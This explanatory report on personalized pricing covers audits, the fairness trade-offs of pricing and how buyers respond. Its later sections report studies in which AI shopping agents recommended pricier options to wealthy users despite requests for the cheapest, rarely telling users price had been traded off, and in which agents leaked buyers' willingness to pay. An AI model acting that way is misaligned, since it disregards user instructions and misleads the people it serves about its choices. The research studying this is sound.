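A separate audit by Fossett, Luca and Xu compared Uber and Lyft fares for identical trips in New York. The fares differed by an average of about 14%, or $3.50 a ride, according to ThePrint. Two companies' prices can differ that much even if neither company personalizes them.

### Delta's use of AI to set fares

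The dispute over Delta Air Lines rests on what executives have said. In December 2023, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that its AI technology could set fares by predicting what people were willing to pay. In 2025, the airline told lawmakers that it had never used, tested or planned any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) presents the two statements together.

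They are compatible if Delta uses dynamic pricing based on what it predicts travellers in general will pay for a seat on a given flight. Hauenstein later said at a 2024 investor event that Delta would have a price available on a particular flight and at a particular time "to you, the individual", which is harder to reconcile with the denial.

Georgetown Law notes that Delta's supplier, Fetcherr, has also described individualized pricing that draws on a customer's past purchases and expected long-term value. Fetcherr works with several airlines, including Virgin Atlantic and WestJet, so its general description does not establish which features Delta uses. Delta aimed to set 20% of its fares with AI in 2025, but that target covers any use of AI, including forecasts of demand for a whole flight.

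Delta says that customers can compare fares without signing in. An auditor could have many real customers search while signed in and signed out at the same moment, with duplicate searches to measure how much fares vary for other reasons. Hannak and colleagues cite a study of this kind, in which Vissers and others looked for price discrimination on the websites of 25 major airlines and found none. That study is more than a decade old and predates Delta's current system.

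JetBlue faced a similar accusation after an employee's reply on social media seemed to suggest that a traveller could get a lower fare by clearing stored browsing data. According to 6abc's *Airlines, grocery retailers accused of surveillance pricing*, the airline said that the employee was wrong and that personal information does not determine its fares. The episode is weak evidence either way, because a fare can also rise as a plane fills up.

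Outsiders may learn more from the FTC's October 2026 orders to Delta, Uber and seven other companies, because the FTC can demand internal records that volunteers' screenshots don't show.

### How common personalized pricing is

Audits have repeatedly found identical prices, or small differences, at most of the sellers they checked. Hepner (2026), a critic of surveillance pricing, called it a "near-ubiquitous feature of the consumer retail economy" in testimony to the US Senate. The audits do not support that description if it means that most shops show each visitor a different price. The FTC more cautiously describes personalized pricing as long established in some markets but not in many others.

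The case for a higher estimate depends mainly on what sellers can do. The vendors' documents in the FTC's 2024 study described tools for targeting individual shoppers, and the patents of Instacart, Uber and Lyft describe more such tools. Lyft's include a score for a rider's willingness to pay. These documents cannot show how many sellers use the tools or how much the tools change prices.

The older audits probably underestimate the practice. Many relied on browsers with little or no history, and most predate the current generation of pricing software. An audit that finds no price differences rules them out only for the traits and products it tested. Hannak and colleagues say they could identify cases of price discrimination in their own work but could not establish its absence.

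The evidence for steering is much firmer, since the European Commission found personalized rankings on most of the sites it checked. Random price tests are also well documented, at Instacart and elsewhere. The clearest evidence of personalized pricing itself concerns discounts, because Uber and Lyft admit to using personal data for them. A University of Nevada, Las Vegas analysis cited by Consumer Reports found that advertised discounts rose from 1.9% of Lyft rides in 2023 to 21.25% in 2025, and from 8.5% to 11.67% of Uber rides. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those discounts depended on the rider's data, or what the same riders would have paid without them.

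## What the seller's objective leaves out

A pricing system can work as its operator intended and still leave the buyer worse off. AI researchers use "misaligned" more often for systems that depart from their operator's aims than for systems like this. Suppose a shop sets its software to maximize revenue and forgets that each kettle costs it $30. The software may set a price of $25 because so many people buy at that price. The shop notices that it loses $5 on every kettle and changes the objective to profit. If the software then charges Ana $44 because she rarely compares shops, the shop has no reason to change the objective again. Ana pays the higher price, though she had no say in the objective.

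Personalized pricing normally advances the seller's aims at some buyers' expense, as in Ana's case. But in a small example from the ZipRecruiter study, the model's recommendations departed from the managers' aims. It recommended some prices above $1,000 a month because its formula counted expected revenue but not customers' goodwill, which the managers cared about. The managers corrected this by capping prices at $499. The cap also removed most of buyers' predicted loss against the $327 baseline, but only because the managers' concern for goodwill happened to protect buyers too.

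The software maximizes (p − c) × D(p, x), the margin times the probability of a sale. If every buyer costs the same to serve, a fact about a buyer can change the price only by changing the estimated probability that they will buy, whatever their reason.

### Need

Willingness to pay depends on a buyer's alternatives as well as on how much they like the product. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay up to $200 for the same hotel room. Ana could stay elsewhere for $120 but would pay $80 extra for the rooftop pool. Ben doesn't care about the pool and would normally pay $120, but an airline has just cancelled his flight and he can't reach another hotel. A system that estimated both limits correctly would charge each of them just under $200.

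Consumer surplus doesn't distinguish the two either, because avoiding a night in the terminal is worth $200 to Ben. Anyone who thinks the hotel should treat him differently needs another reason, such as the unfairness of profiting from an emergency.

People accept some prices that rise with urgency. The Capitol Forum's *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination* gives last-minute airline tickets as a case where convention already justifies paying more. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, observes that airlines have long charged very different prices for identical seats without much protest, but adds that travellers may not notice the differences. When a hotel is almost full, charging everybody a high price can also keep the last rooms for the people who want them most. Raising the price for Ben alone in a half-empty hotel has no such benefit.

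A low willingness to pay is just as ambiguous. Bar-Gill points out that a tight budget can hold it below the benefit a person would get. Someone with $15 to spare may need a medicine more than a richer person who would pay $60 for it. In that case, a personalized price of $15 could do a lot of good.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, argue that for goods such as vaccines, bed nets and small loans, charging more to people who can afford it can pay for lower prices for people who can't. More people then get the product, and the seller's revenue may also rise, or a public subsidy may go further. This works when poorer buyers respond most to price, but a poor buyer with only one pharmacy within reach may respond less.

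### Prices that track race or income

A seller can charge racial or income groups different prices without recording anyone's race or income. Location, device and browsing history can act as proxies, which are data that correlate with group membership. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that never mentions a group still hurts it more than others. According to ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*, US law prohibits this kind of unintentional discrimination in housing and employment, but not in online pricing.

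In 2012, the Wall Street Journal simulated visits to the Staples website from more than 42,000 US ZIP codes and checked the price of the same stapler from each, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. Across several products, prices differed by about 8% on average. VentureBeat reports that the biggest factor was a discount for customers within 20 miles of a rival store, which left lower-income areas with higher prices.

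The Journal also found varying prices or offers at other companies, including Home Depot. The companies replied that physical stores do the same and that the differences reflected local costs, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. Local costs could explain some of the variation, but they are a poor explanation for a discount that depends on how close a competitor is. Such a discount looks much more like the two shops on a street cutting prices for the customers they might lose.

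The Princeton Review sold online tutoring for the SAT, a university entrance test, and asked for a ZIP code before showing a price. After Harvard students discovered that the price varied, Larson, Mattu and Angwin (2015), in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, collected the prices for every US ZIP code and matched them with census data for 26,892 areas. The most expensive package cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400, depending on the area.

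Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices. Income did not explain the difference. The ratio was 2.2 in areas with incomes below the national median and 1.4 in areas above it. The results were similar when New York City, where everyone saw the top price, was excluded. One ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, was 70.5% Asian and had a median household income of $41,884, well below the national figure, and its residents were quoted $8,400.

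The Princeton Review told ProPublica that its prices reflected local costs and competition, and that tutors usually lived in the same area as their students. It called the differences in impact "incidental" and noted that journalists and people who vote Democratic were also concentrated in expensive areas. If New York tutors cost more, part of the price gap isn't price discrimination. The prices were also set for whole regions, some spanning several states, rather than for each person. Larson and colleagues had no data on the company's costs or on who bought the tutoring. They did show that pricing by location can produce a large difference between ethnic groups, even among people in poorer areas.

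Chicago requires ride-hailing companies, including Uber and Lyft, to publish anonymized trip records. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with about 100 million of these trips from 2018 and 2019 and removed shared rides and incomplete records, leaving about 68 million. They calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract, an area with roughly 1,200 to 8,000 residents, and compared it with the residents' demographics.

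To do this, they chose a threshold, such as 20% non-white residents, and split the tracts into those below and those above it. The effect size at that threshold is

d = (average fare below − average fare above) / standard deviation of fares

A negative d means fares were higher where the group's share was larger. Pandey and Caliskan repeated the calculation at many thresholds and combined the results into a weighted average. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

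| Residents' characteristic | Ride-hailing, by pickup area | Ride-hailing, by drop-off area | Taxis, by drop-off area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Ride-hailing fares per mile were somewhat higher in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, but taxi fares were not. Ride-hailing fares were much more strongly linked to age, and were lower in neighbourhoods with older residents.

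The cause is unclear. Slower trips may explain the higher fares, because ride-hailing companies charge for time and trips ending in poorer and less white areas also took longer per mile. The effects on time per mile were almost as large as those on fares. Drivers may also avoid some neighbourhoods, or bonuses may draw them elsewhere, and the resulting shortage could push fares up. Pandey and Caliskan could not test this because the companies do not publish where they send drivers or how many ride requests go unanswered. They also analysed one neighbourhood characteristic at a time, although poverty and race overlap in Chicago.

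Uber replied that correlation is not causation and that Pandey and Caliskan's study had left out land use, trip purpose and time of day (Block Club Chicago, *Uber, Lyft Charges More For Riders Going To Chicago's Non-White Neighborhoods*, 2020). Lyft called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said that race played no part in its prices. The researchers agreed that their findings could not show what caused the differences.

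Both companies were responding to an early draft. Lu (2020), in *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas*, reported higher fares where residents had less education, but the paper's final version found higher fares where they had more. The final version still found higher fares in non-white areas, though that pattern may not have lasted. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) found that by 2023 trips in Chicago's southern regions, where many of the city's poorer and less white neighbourhoods lie, cost substantially less than trips elsewhere. Shorter trips could explain some of the difference.

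The Chicago records contain no information about riders, so they are evidence about dynamic pricing by location, not personalized pricing. They are still relevant because a system that personalizes prices can use location as one of many possible proxies.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A seller that wanted to avoid these disparities would first have to decide what to make equal. Kallus and Zhou define several measures. In the table below, P is the price a person sees, x is their features, a and b are two groups, and D is 1 if the person buys and 0 if not.

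| What should be equal | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prices for people with the same features | p(x, a) = p(x, b) |
| Average price that each group sees | E[P given a] = E[P given b] |
| Prices among the people in each group who buy | P is independent of group, given D |
| Share of each group that buys | E[D given a] = E[D given b] |

Suppose a shop charges $10 to people who live near a rival and $12 to everyone else. In group A, 80% of people live near a rival, and in group B only 30% do. The shop treats neighbours identically, so it meets the first condition. But group A is charged an average of $10.40 and group B $11.40, so the shop fails the second. It could close the gap by charging neighbours from different groups different prices, but that would break the first condition. The only way to satisfy both is to charge everyone the same price.

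Even a uniform price can give two groups unequal access. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would buy at $11, the seller can sell to equal shares of both groups only by offering group B a lower price than group A.

Looking only at buyers can also be misleading. Suppose a shop offers half of group A and half of group B a price of $10, and everyone else $12. Everyone in group A buys, while people in group B buy only at $10. The average price paid is $11 in group A and $10 in group B. An auditor who saw only the receipts might conclude that the shop favours group B, although half of that group bought nothing. Kallus and Zhou nevertheless see a reason to look at buyers separately, because a price affects a person's welfare only if they buy.

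A further measure covers errors in the demand model. A seller with few records from one group may estimate its demand badly and charge prices that are wrong even by the seller's own standard. Better data could fix these errors, but not the conflicts in the examples above, which arise even if every estimate is correct.

The right measure probably depends on the product. Access matters most for a vaccine, while price is the complaint when a pink razor costs more than an identical blue one. Lawmakers could make any of these measures a constraint on pricing software, but maximizing profit alone will satisfy any of them only by coincidence.

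### Charging people for their mistakes

The usual economic model assumes that buyers know what a product is worth to them. Bar-Gill, a law professor at Harvard, argues that willingness to pay combines what people want with what they wrongly believe. In one example, two people would get the same benefit from joining a health club, and neither will go more than once a month. One knows this, but the other expects to go every week and is therefore willing to pay more.

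Suppose a membership is worth $50 to a buyer who believes it is worth $80. The club's software correctly estimates that the buyer would pay up to $80 and sets a price of $75. The buyer accepts, expecting to gain $5, but loses $25.

In the film-download example, perfect price discrimination reduced every buyer's surplus to zero. A buyer who overestimates the product's value can end up with a negative surplus. Varian's proof that a perfectly informed monopolist reaches an efficient outcome assumes that the trade leaves the buyer no worse off, but a mistaken buyer accepts trades that violate this assumption. Such trades can also waste resources. If the membership costs the club $30 to supply, the club gains $45, which is $20 more than the buyer's $25 loss. If it costs $60, the club gains only $15, and together they are $10 worse off than if the buyer had not joined.

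A uniform price can also exploit buyers' mistakes, but it often limits the harm to buyers. Suppose three people would each get $50 of value from a club membership that costs nothing to supply, but they believe it is worth $50, $65 and $80. The club's best uniform price is $50, which earns $150 and leaves nobody worse off. If the club charges each person what they believe the membership is worth, it earns $195. The extra $45 comes entirely from the two people who are mistaken. Under a uniform price, the club could not overcharge them without losing the customer who judged the value correctly.

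A seller can profit from a buyer's mistake even if its software doesn't recognize the mistake, because the software learns only that people with certain features keep buying at high prices. Bar-Gill adds that sellers have good reason to encourage overestimates, and that people often underestimate the cost of credit cards, phone plans and mortgages. In another of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card is worth $60 a year to someone who sees a $50 annual fee and expects never to pay late. The cardholder then pays two late fees of $25, for a total of $100, and so loses $40.

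The evidence that buyers make such mistakes is much better than the evidence that sellers use personal data to find them. Bar-Gill relies mainly on trade publications for the latter, including one that mentions adapting to a consumer's "frame of mind". Competition may also help buyers, since a rival can sometimes win customers by correcting a mistake. Buyers can also undervalue a product. If someone believes that a product is worth only $50 to them when it is actually worth $80, a personalized price of $45 could persuade them to buy it and leave them $35 better off.

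It is also hard to say what counts as a mistake. A gym member who rarely goes may still like having the option. Sellers have little reason to work out how much of a customer's willingness to pay comes from mistakes, and regulators would need a lot of data to do so.

### Whether the buyer can simply refuse

Most sellers are misaligned with their customers by the definition used here, including a shopkeeper who uses paper price tags and wants more money. We don't usually call that shopkeeper's pricing tools misaligned. Customers can refuse a price they dislike, so a sale should leave them at least as well off, by their own estimate, as buying nothing.

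That guarantee protects the buyer, but only a little. In the film example, the person who valued the download at $10 paid $6 under the uniform price, a surplus of $4. When the seller asks that person for $10, refusing saves the $10 but doesn't recover the $4. To recover it, the buyer would have to find the download elsewhere for $6, and would first need a reason to look.

Many buyers don't know that the price is personal. When the FTC proposed its policy statement, Ferguson said that shoppers expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, the Associated Press reported. A shopper who believes this would take a $44 price for a kettle as the going rate. One who knew that the price was based on their own browsing record might check it on a friend's phone or try another shop.

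Knowing that other guests had paid $120 would not be enough to help Ben refuse a $200 room, because he has nowhere else to stay and would spend the night in the terminal. A buyer with good alternatives can credibly threaten to leave, and the software already offers that buyer a lower price because their demand is elastic. The highest prices therefore go to the people who find it hardest to refuse. The right to refuse is also of little use to the mistaken gym member, because the $75 price looks like a bargain.

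Ben's problem is partly an ordinary lack of competition, and a hotel with a single price could also charge him too much. But under a single price, he benefits from other guests' ability to refuse. The hotel can't ask him for $200 without asking everyone for $200, and guests with other options would go elsewhere. Once the hotel can set his price separately, their options no longer protect him. This is a better reason to single out personalized pricing than the seller's desire for more money, which is true of every shop.

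### What the optimizer framing adds

Thinking of the system as an optimizer helps predict which changes will benefit buyers. A more accurate demand model won't necessarily benefit them, since it may detect more emergencies like Ben's. Testing for malfunctions won't help, because the software can pass every test its operator cares about. Changing the objective or limiting what the software may do is more promising.

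Suppose a seller did include buyers in the objective by adding consumer surplus with a weight of λ, between 0 and 1. When the price rises by a small amount, consumer surplus falls by that amount on each sale, so the condition for the best price becomes

(1 − λ) × D = (p − c) × (−D′)

and the markup rule becomes

p = c × e / (e − 1 + λ)

If the cost is $10 and the elasticity is 2, the price is $20 when λ is 0, $13.33 when λ is 0.5, and $10, the same as the cost, when λ is 1. A seller with no rivals has no financial reason to choose a λ above 0.

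Even this seller's software would miss much of what matters to buyers. It would estimate consumer surplus from purchases, so it would record a $5 gain for the gym member who had lost $25. It would also give a dollar the same weight for rich and poor buyers, and it would not check for differences between racial groups. Adding a term for buyers therefore doesn't settle how to measure their interests or how much weight to give each buyer's.

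The framing also doesn't show how often buyers lose or by how much, because that depends on competition, the seller's data and the baseline price. In the street example, both shops' systems maximized profit, and every customer paid the same or less. The seller is still responsible for the software's prices, because it chooses the objective and the data and can impose a cap, as ZipRecruiter's managers did.

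## How buyers can respond, and whether their AI agents help

Pricing software learns from what buyers do, so buyers can change its prices by behaving differently. They can hide their purchase history, wait, act as though they care more about price than they do, or ask someone with a lower price to buy for them. Acquisti and Varian (2001) point out in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* that nobody has to join a loyalty programme, and that people can reject cookies or pay with several cards. Few people would change their postcode to save money on a book, but many might delete a cookie or put off buying.

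### When tracking earns the seller nothing

Acquisti and Varian wanted to explain why sellers were spending heavily on tracking buyers when economic theory implied that they could not profit from tracking buyers who expected it. In their simplest model, a seller with no rivals and no costs announces its pricing rule in advance and keeps to it.

Suppose ten people each want one film download a week for two weeks. Five value each film at $10 and five at $6. If the seller charges everyone $6, it sells 20 films and earns $120. If it charges everyone $10, it sells ten and earns $100.

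Now suppose the seller tracks purchases. It charges $10 in the first week, which only the keen buyers pay. In the second week it charges $10 to anyone who bought in the first week and $6 to everyone else. If the keen buyers don't anticipate this, the seller earns $130.

A keen buyer who does anticipate this can skip the first week and get a film for $6 in the second, for a surplus of $4. To keep that buyer purchasing in both weeks, the seller must leave them at least $4 of the $20 the two films are worth to them. So it can collect at most $16 from each keen buyer, and its revenue falls to 5 × $16 + 5 × $6 = $110. That is less than it would earn by charging everyone $6 and keeping no records. Deleting cookies gives keen buyers a second way to get the $6 price, but the $16 limit doesn't change.

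Tracking earns the seller $110, exactly halfway between the $100 and $120 it could earn from its two possible uniform prices. Tracking revenue is halfway between the two for any number of keen and reluctant buyers, so the better uniform price always earns at least as much.

The result fails if enough buyers are short-sighted, or if hiding is too expensive or difficult. It also changes if the seller cannot commit to its announced prices. In the second week, such a seller will want to charge $10 to anyone who has shown they would pay it, whatever it promised earlier. Buyers who expect this may vary their purchases at random to hide what they would pay. Acquisti and Varian cite work by Miguel Villas-Boas in which a seller without rivals is worse off because it can't resist targeting its prices.

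Buyers may also want the seller to recognize them. Suppose one-click checkout is worth $3 to each keen buyer and nothing to the others. The seller charges everyone $6 in the first week. In the second, it charges $8 to customers who log in and use one-click checkout, and $6 to anonymous visitors. Keen buyers log in because they pay only $2 more for something worth $3 to them. The seller earns $130, and the keen buyers are better off too. When sellers compete, though, a customer who switches loses the personalized service, so the current seller can charge a high price for it.

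In the simplest model, buyers are protected because they understand how the seller uses their records. Ana thinks $44 is the going rate for the kettle, so she has no reason to delete her cookies. Shiller argued that even a buyer who knows about the tracking may not know which habits to change.

### Why hiding can be a signal

Hiding from tracking works best when all sorts of people do it. If only keen buyers delete their cookies, a visitor without cookies is probably keen, and the seller can charge them more.

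In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) study buyers who fully control their data. Each buyer can prove facts about themselves to a seller or keep them private, but cannot lie. The seller draws conclusions from both what buyers show and what they withhold.

Suppose people's valuations of a film are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and supplying it is free. Without any data, the seller charges $5 and half of the people buy. Now suppose each person has a certificate of the most they would pay and can choose whether to show it to the seller. Someone who would pay at most $3 can show it and get the film for $3, but they gain nothing, because the price equals the film's value to them.

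The seller may suspect that buyers who don't show their certificates are hiding a willingness to pay more. In the worst case, it assumes that each of them would pay $10 and charges them that. Withholding the certificate is then no better than showing it, so everyone may as well show it, and the seller takes the whole surplus. Economists call this unravelling. Ali and colleagues prove that when a seller has no rivals and buyers must reveal everything or nothing, no buyer does better than under a uniform price. Some outcomes leave every buyer with no surplus.

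Buyers who hide may also give up something they enjoy. Lin, Duan and Huang (2024), in *Learning From Social Interactions*, model two friends who can chat online about a new product before it goes on sale. People tend to talk to others who share their tastes, so frequent chat suggests that the friends value the product similarly. The seller sees whether the first friend buys and uses this to set the second friend's price.

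Only people who value the product highly have a reason to chat less, to look like a pair with different tastes. They give up a conversation they would have enjoyed, and a seller that expects this does not assume that people who chat less have different tastes. It sometimes sets a personalized price and sometimes a uniform one. In the model, the manipulation can leave these buyers worse off, while the seller's revenue hardly changes.

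### Choosing what to disclose

Buyers of the film do better if they can prove part of the truth. Suppose that they can prove that their valuation lies within a certain range:

| What the buyer proves | Price without disclosure | Price with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $5 to $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Worth $2.50 to $5 | $5, so they don't buy | $2.50 |
| Worth $1.25 to $2.50 | $5, so they don't buy | $1.25 |

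The ranges continue to halve below $1.25. Within each range, the seller's most profitable price is the lowest valuation, because a higher price would lose too many sales. Everyone now buys, nobody pays more than before, and profit and consumer surplus both rise by a third. A person who values the film at $4 pays $2.50 because the seller can't tell them apart from someone who values it at $2.60. Ali and colleagues show that, whatever the spread of valuations, some set of ranges helps buyers without hurting any of them.

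When sellers compete, buyers can gain even from all-or-nothing disclosure. In the earlier example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a ten-block street, and people would pay $1 to avoid walking a block. In this version, each buyer can choose which shops learn where they live.

People near the middle tell both shops where they live, and the shops compete hard for them. People who live within two and a half blocks of shop A tell only shop B, which knows they are hard to win and offers them the product at cost. Shop A knows only that the visitors who don't tell it where they live are close by, so it charges them all the same price. Its most profitable price for the group is $5 above cost, because at $6 above cost it would keep only four-fifths of them and earn less. People who live equally close to shop B tell only shop A.

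| Distance from shop A | Markup with single prices | Markup if both shops know every address | Markup if buyers choose who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next door | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| 2 blocks | $10 | $6 | $5 |
| 4 blocks | $10 | $2 | $2 |
| 5 blocks | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Average for the whole street | $10 | $5 | $3.75 |

Shop A correctly takes silence as a sign that a visitor lives nearby, but it still has to charge all silent visitors the same price, so the people next door benefit from being grouped with those two blocks away.

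This matters for privacy laws that let people accept or refuse tracking, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Ali and colleagues conclude that this choice can be enough to benefit buyers in a competitive market, provided that they can disclose their information to some sellers and not others. If a seller has no rivals, buyers also need to be able to choose how much to reveal.

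The model gives buyers advantages that real shoppers lack. They can prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest, and they coordinate on groups that help them, though the model doesn't explain how, and its rules also allow outcomes that are worse for them. The model also leaves out what sellers can infer from other people's data. If a shopper withholds their income but most of the neighbours on their street have disclosed theirs, a seller may still be able to estimate it.

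### Buying through someone else

A buyer who is offered a high price can ask someone who is offered a lower one to make the purchase. Karan, Balepur and Sundaram (2024), in *Oh the Prices You'll See*, design an exchange for this. Suppose a site offers you a pair of shoes for $60 and offers a stranger the same pair for $50. The exchange matches you with the stranger, and you pay $56. If the exchange keeps 5%, the stranger receives $53.20, buys the shoes for $50 and makes $3.20. You save $4.

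The researchers simulated 100 shoppers with an average price of $50 and an exchange that kept 40% of each payment. The savings depended on how widely the seller's prices varied:

| Spread of the seller's prices | Fall in the average net cost to shoppers |
|---|---|
| High, from near $0 to near $100 | 66% |
| Medium | about 15% |
| Low | 0% |

The gains were uneven because a shopper with a low price could profit many times by buying for others, while one with a high price could save only once. In the high-spread case, the variation in what people paid, net of these profits, more than doubled. Karan and colleagues also had the exchange set transaction prices to minimize the average cost. Hardly anyone traded, because those prices gave the people buying for others no reward for their time.

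In a model of real airline fares, where the highest price was about $276 and the lowest was only $6 less, the exchange reduced the average fare by about 0.75%. Most audits have found similarly small price differences, so an exchange would currently save most shoppers very little. It would save the most where a seller personalized prices aggressively.

The simulation also assumes that the seller does not respond. Varian listed preventing resale as a condition for price discrimination, and this exchange is a form of resale. A seller that noticed one account buying 20 pairs of shoes could limit purchases, or withdraw the low price from people who needed it.

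The exchange doesn't necessarily put shoppers first either, because an intermediary that maximizes its own revenue has interests that only partly match the buyer's. In the simulation, it earned the most, around $2,200, by keeping about 80% of each payment. The shoppers would otherwise have paid the seller $5,000 in total.

### What an AI agent reveals to the seller

An AI shopping agent is a language model that searches, compares and sometimes buys on a person's behalf. It could make many of these tactics easy, such as checking a price from several accounts or at twenty shops instead of two. But to choose well, the agent needs information about the buyer, which can also help a seller estimate what the buyer would pay.

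In *When Agents Shop for You*, Soogand Alavi and Salar Nozari, marketing researchers at the University of Iowa, tested how much an AI shopping agent reveals about its buyer to the seller. One AI agent shopped for wireless headphones, and another played a shop assistant with five models priced from $50 to $400. The two agents talked for up to four rounds. A third agent then read the conversation, without seeing the shop's catalogue, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

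In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent received a description of a person but no dollar figure. The descriptions ranged from a graduate student on a very tight budget to an audiophile with an expensive home system, and the researchers had matched each description to a willingness to pay between $50 and $500. In the other half, the researchers gave the agent a maximum budget in dollars and told it to keep the figure strictly confidential.

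| Target willingness to pay | Average estimate, described buyer | Average estimate, described buyer with personal details removed | Average estimate, confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The slope is the average change in the estimate when the target rises by $1. The estimate rose by $1 with a description but by only 21 cents with a confidential budget. The estimates were also much closer together with a confidential budget.

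For the third column, another AI agent removed details such as jobs, hobbies and possessions from the finished conversations. The estimates hardly changed, because the conversations still showed how the buyer shopped. The student's agent considered whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and did not object to the $400 pair. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning that an agent that represents someone faithfully also shops like them. The redaction was not perfect, since some opening messages still asked for something "reasonably priced".

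In a further test, the researchers rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, such as "budget" or "afford". The slope fell to 0.85. The estimate for a retired recording engineer with a dedicated listening room was still close, at $520 for a target of $500. A student described only by course, flat and bus journeys got an estimate of $142 for a target of $50.

The researchers based these targets on their judgement of what such people would pay, not on measurements of real buyers. When they wrote two more descriptions for the $300 target, the average estimates for the three descriptions were $290, $386 and $480. Although the slope was 1.00, only 58% of individual estimates fell within 25% of the target. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so the buyer and the reader may have shared assumptions about how students and audiophiles shop.

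Alavi and Nozari show that a seller could learn a lot from an agent's questions, but their experiment does not show that buyers with agents currently pay more, because the shop assistant did not use the estimates to set prices. A real seller could also combine the conversation with browsing data, which the third agent did not have.

### When the buyer's own agent picks dearer options

An agent can also cost the buyer money without revealing anything to the seller. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials with 13 language models that recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Every user chose from the same 200 options at the same prices, so the agent could affect what people paid only through the options it recommended.

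The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The users made identical requests, such as "Find me a flight". Depending on the trial, the agent could look up the user's traits, read some or all of ten emails, or see nothing about them. It then recommended five options. If P is the average price of those five, the gap is

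Δ = E[P given a wealthy user] − E[P given a user short of money]

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where they gave enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect. When it could look up all five traits, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average, and the insurance plans cost $284 a month more.

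The gap came more from higher prices for wealthy users than from lower prices for poor users. Compared with the choices of an agent that knew nothing about the user, the models' flights cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users. For insurance, the averages were $172 more and $14 less.

#### Asking for the cheapest option

A wealthy user may well want a better seat or more complete insurance, and someone short of money may be glad to be shown cheaper options. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore caution that a gap does not by itself show that the agent has harmed anyone. Harm is clearer when a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent recommends a different one.

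Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, did this often. When users asked for the cheapest flight, its recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for the others, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Users rarely learned from the responses that price had been weighed against anything else. A dollar limit, such as "Under $200", worked better than the word "cheapest" and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

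This is misalignment as AI researchers usually use the word, because the agent departed from its user's instructions. Nobody had told it to, and no seller was paying it.

#### Withholding data from the agent

The researchers also blocked one trait at a time so that the agent couldn't look it up. The table shows the remaining gap between wealthy users and those short of money for three of the models, in dollars for flights and dollars a month for insurance.

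| Trait withheld | Claude Opus 4.8, flights / insurance | GPT-5.5, flights / insurance | Gemini 2.5 Flash, flights / insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 / 284 | 92 / 122 | 177 / 217 |
| Finances | 4 / −9 | −1 / −14 | 17 / −3 |
| Employment | 224 / 317 | 123 / 171 | 197 / 246 |
| Health | 176 / 323 | 88 / 126 | 155 / 219 |
| Life events | 214 / 287 | 96 / 124 | 178 / 232 |
| Neighbourhood | 214 / 317 | 99 / 131 | 178 / 236 |

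Withholding financial information almost eliminated the gap, but withholding other details mostly left it in place or widened it. Hiding employment widened the gap in GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations by as much as 40%. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that when other details were missing, the models gave more weight to the financial information they still had.

The result for finances is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers combined the five traits in every possible way, so half of the wealthy users had hourly or entry-level jobs and half lived in poor neighbourhoods. This meant an agent couldn't infer a user's finances from their job or address. In real life these traits are correlated, so an agent that can't see a user's bank balance can guess at it from their job title. The gap also compares users only by their finances, so it wouldn't show if an agent started recommending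 more expensive flights to executives instead.

Agents could also infer a buyer's wealth from emails, such as a tax message mentioning $847,000 in capital gains. When agents could open the whole inbox, the flight gap was on average a third as large as when they could look up the traits directly. Limiting agents to fewer emails sometimes widened the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, and when limited to two emails, it opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials.

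The study used invented people at the extremes of wealth and a single request each, so it can't show how large the gaps would be for ordinary users. The behaviour isn't inevitable, though, since GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances in 87% of trials but had a gap in flight prices of only $13 between rich and poor users.

### Bargaining between agents

AI agents could bring haggling back to online shopping. A seller's agent can start high and lower its price until the buyer accepts, so different buyers pay different amounts. The price then depends partly on whose agent bargains better.

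Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five language models. The buyer's agent had a secret maximum price b, and the seller's agent had a secret minimum price s. If they agreed on a price p, the buyer's share of the gains was

(b − p) / (b − s)

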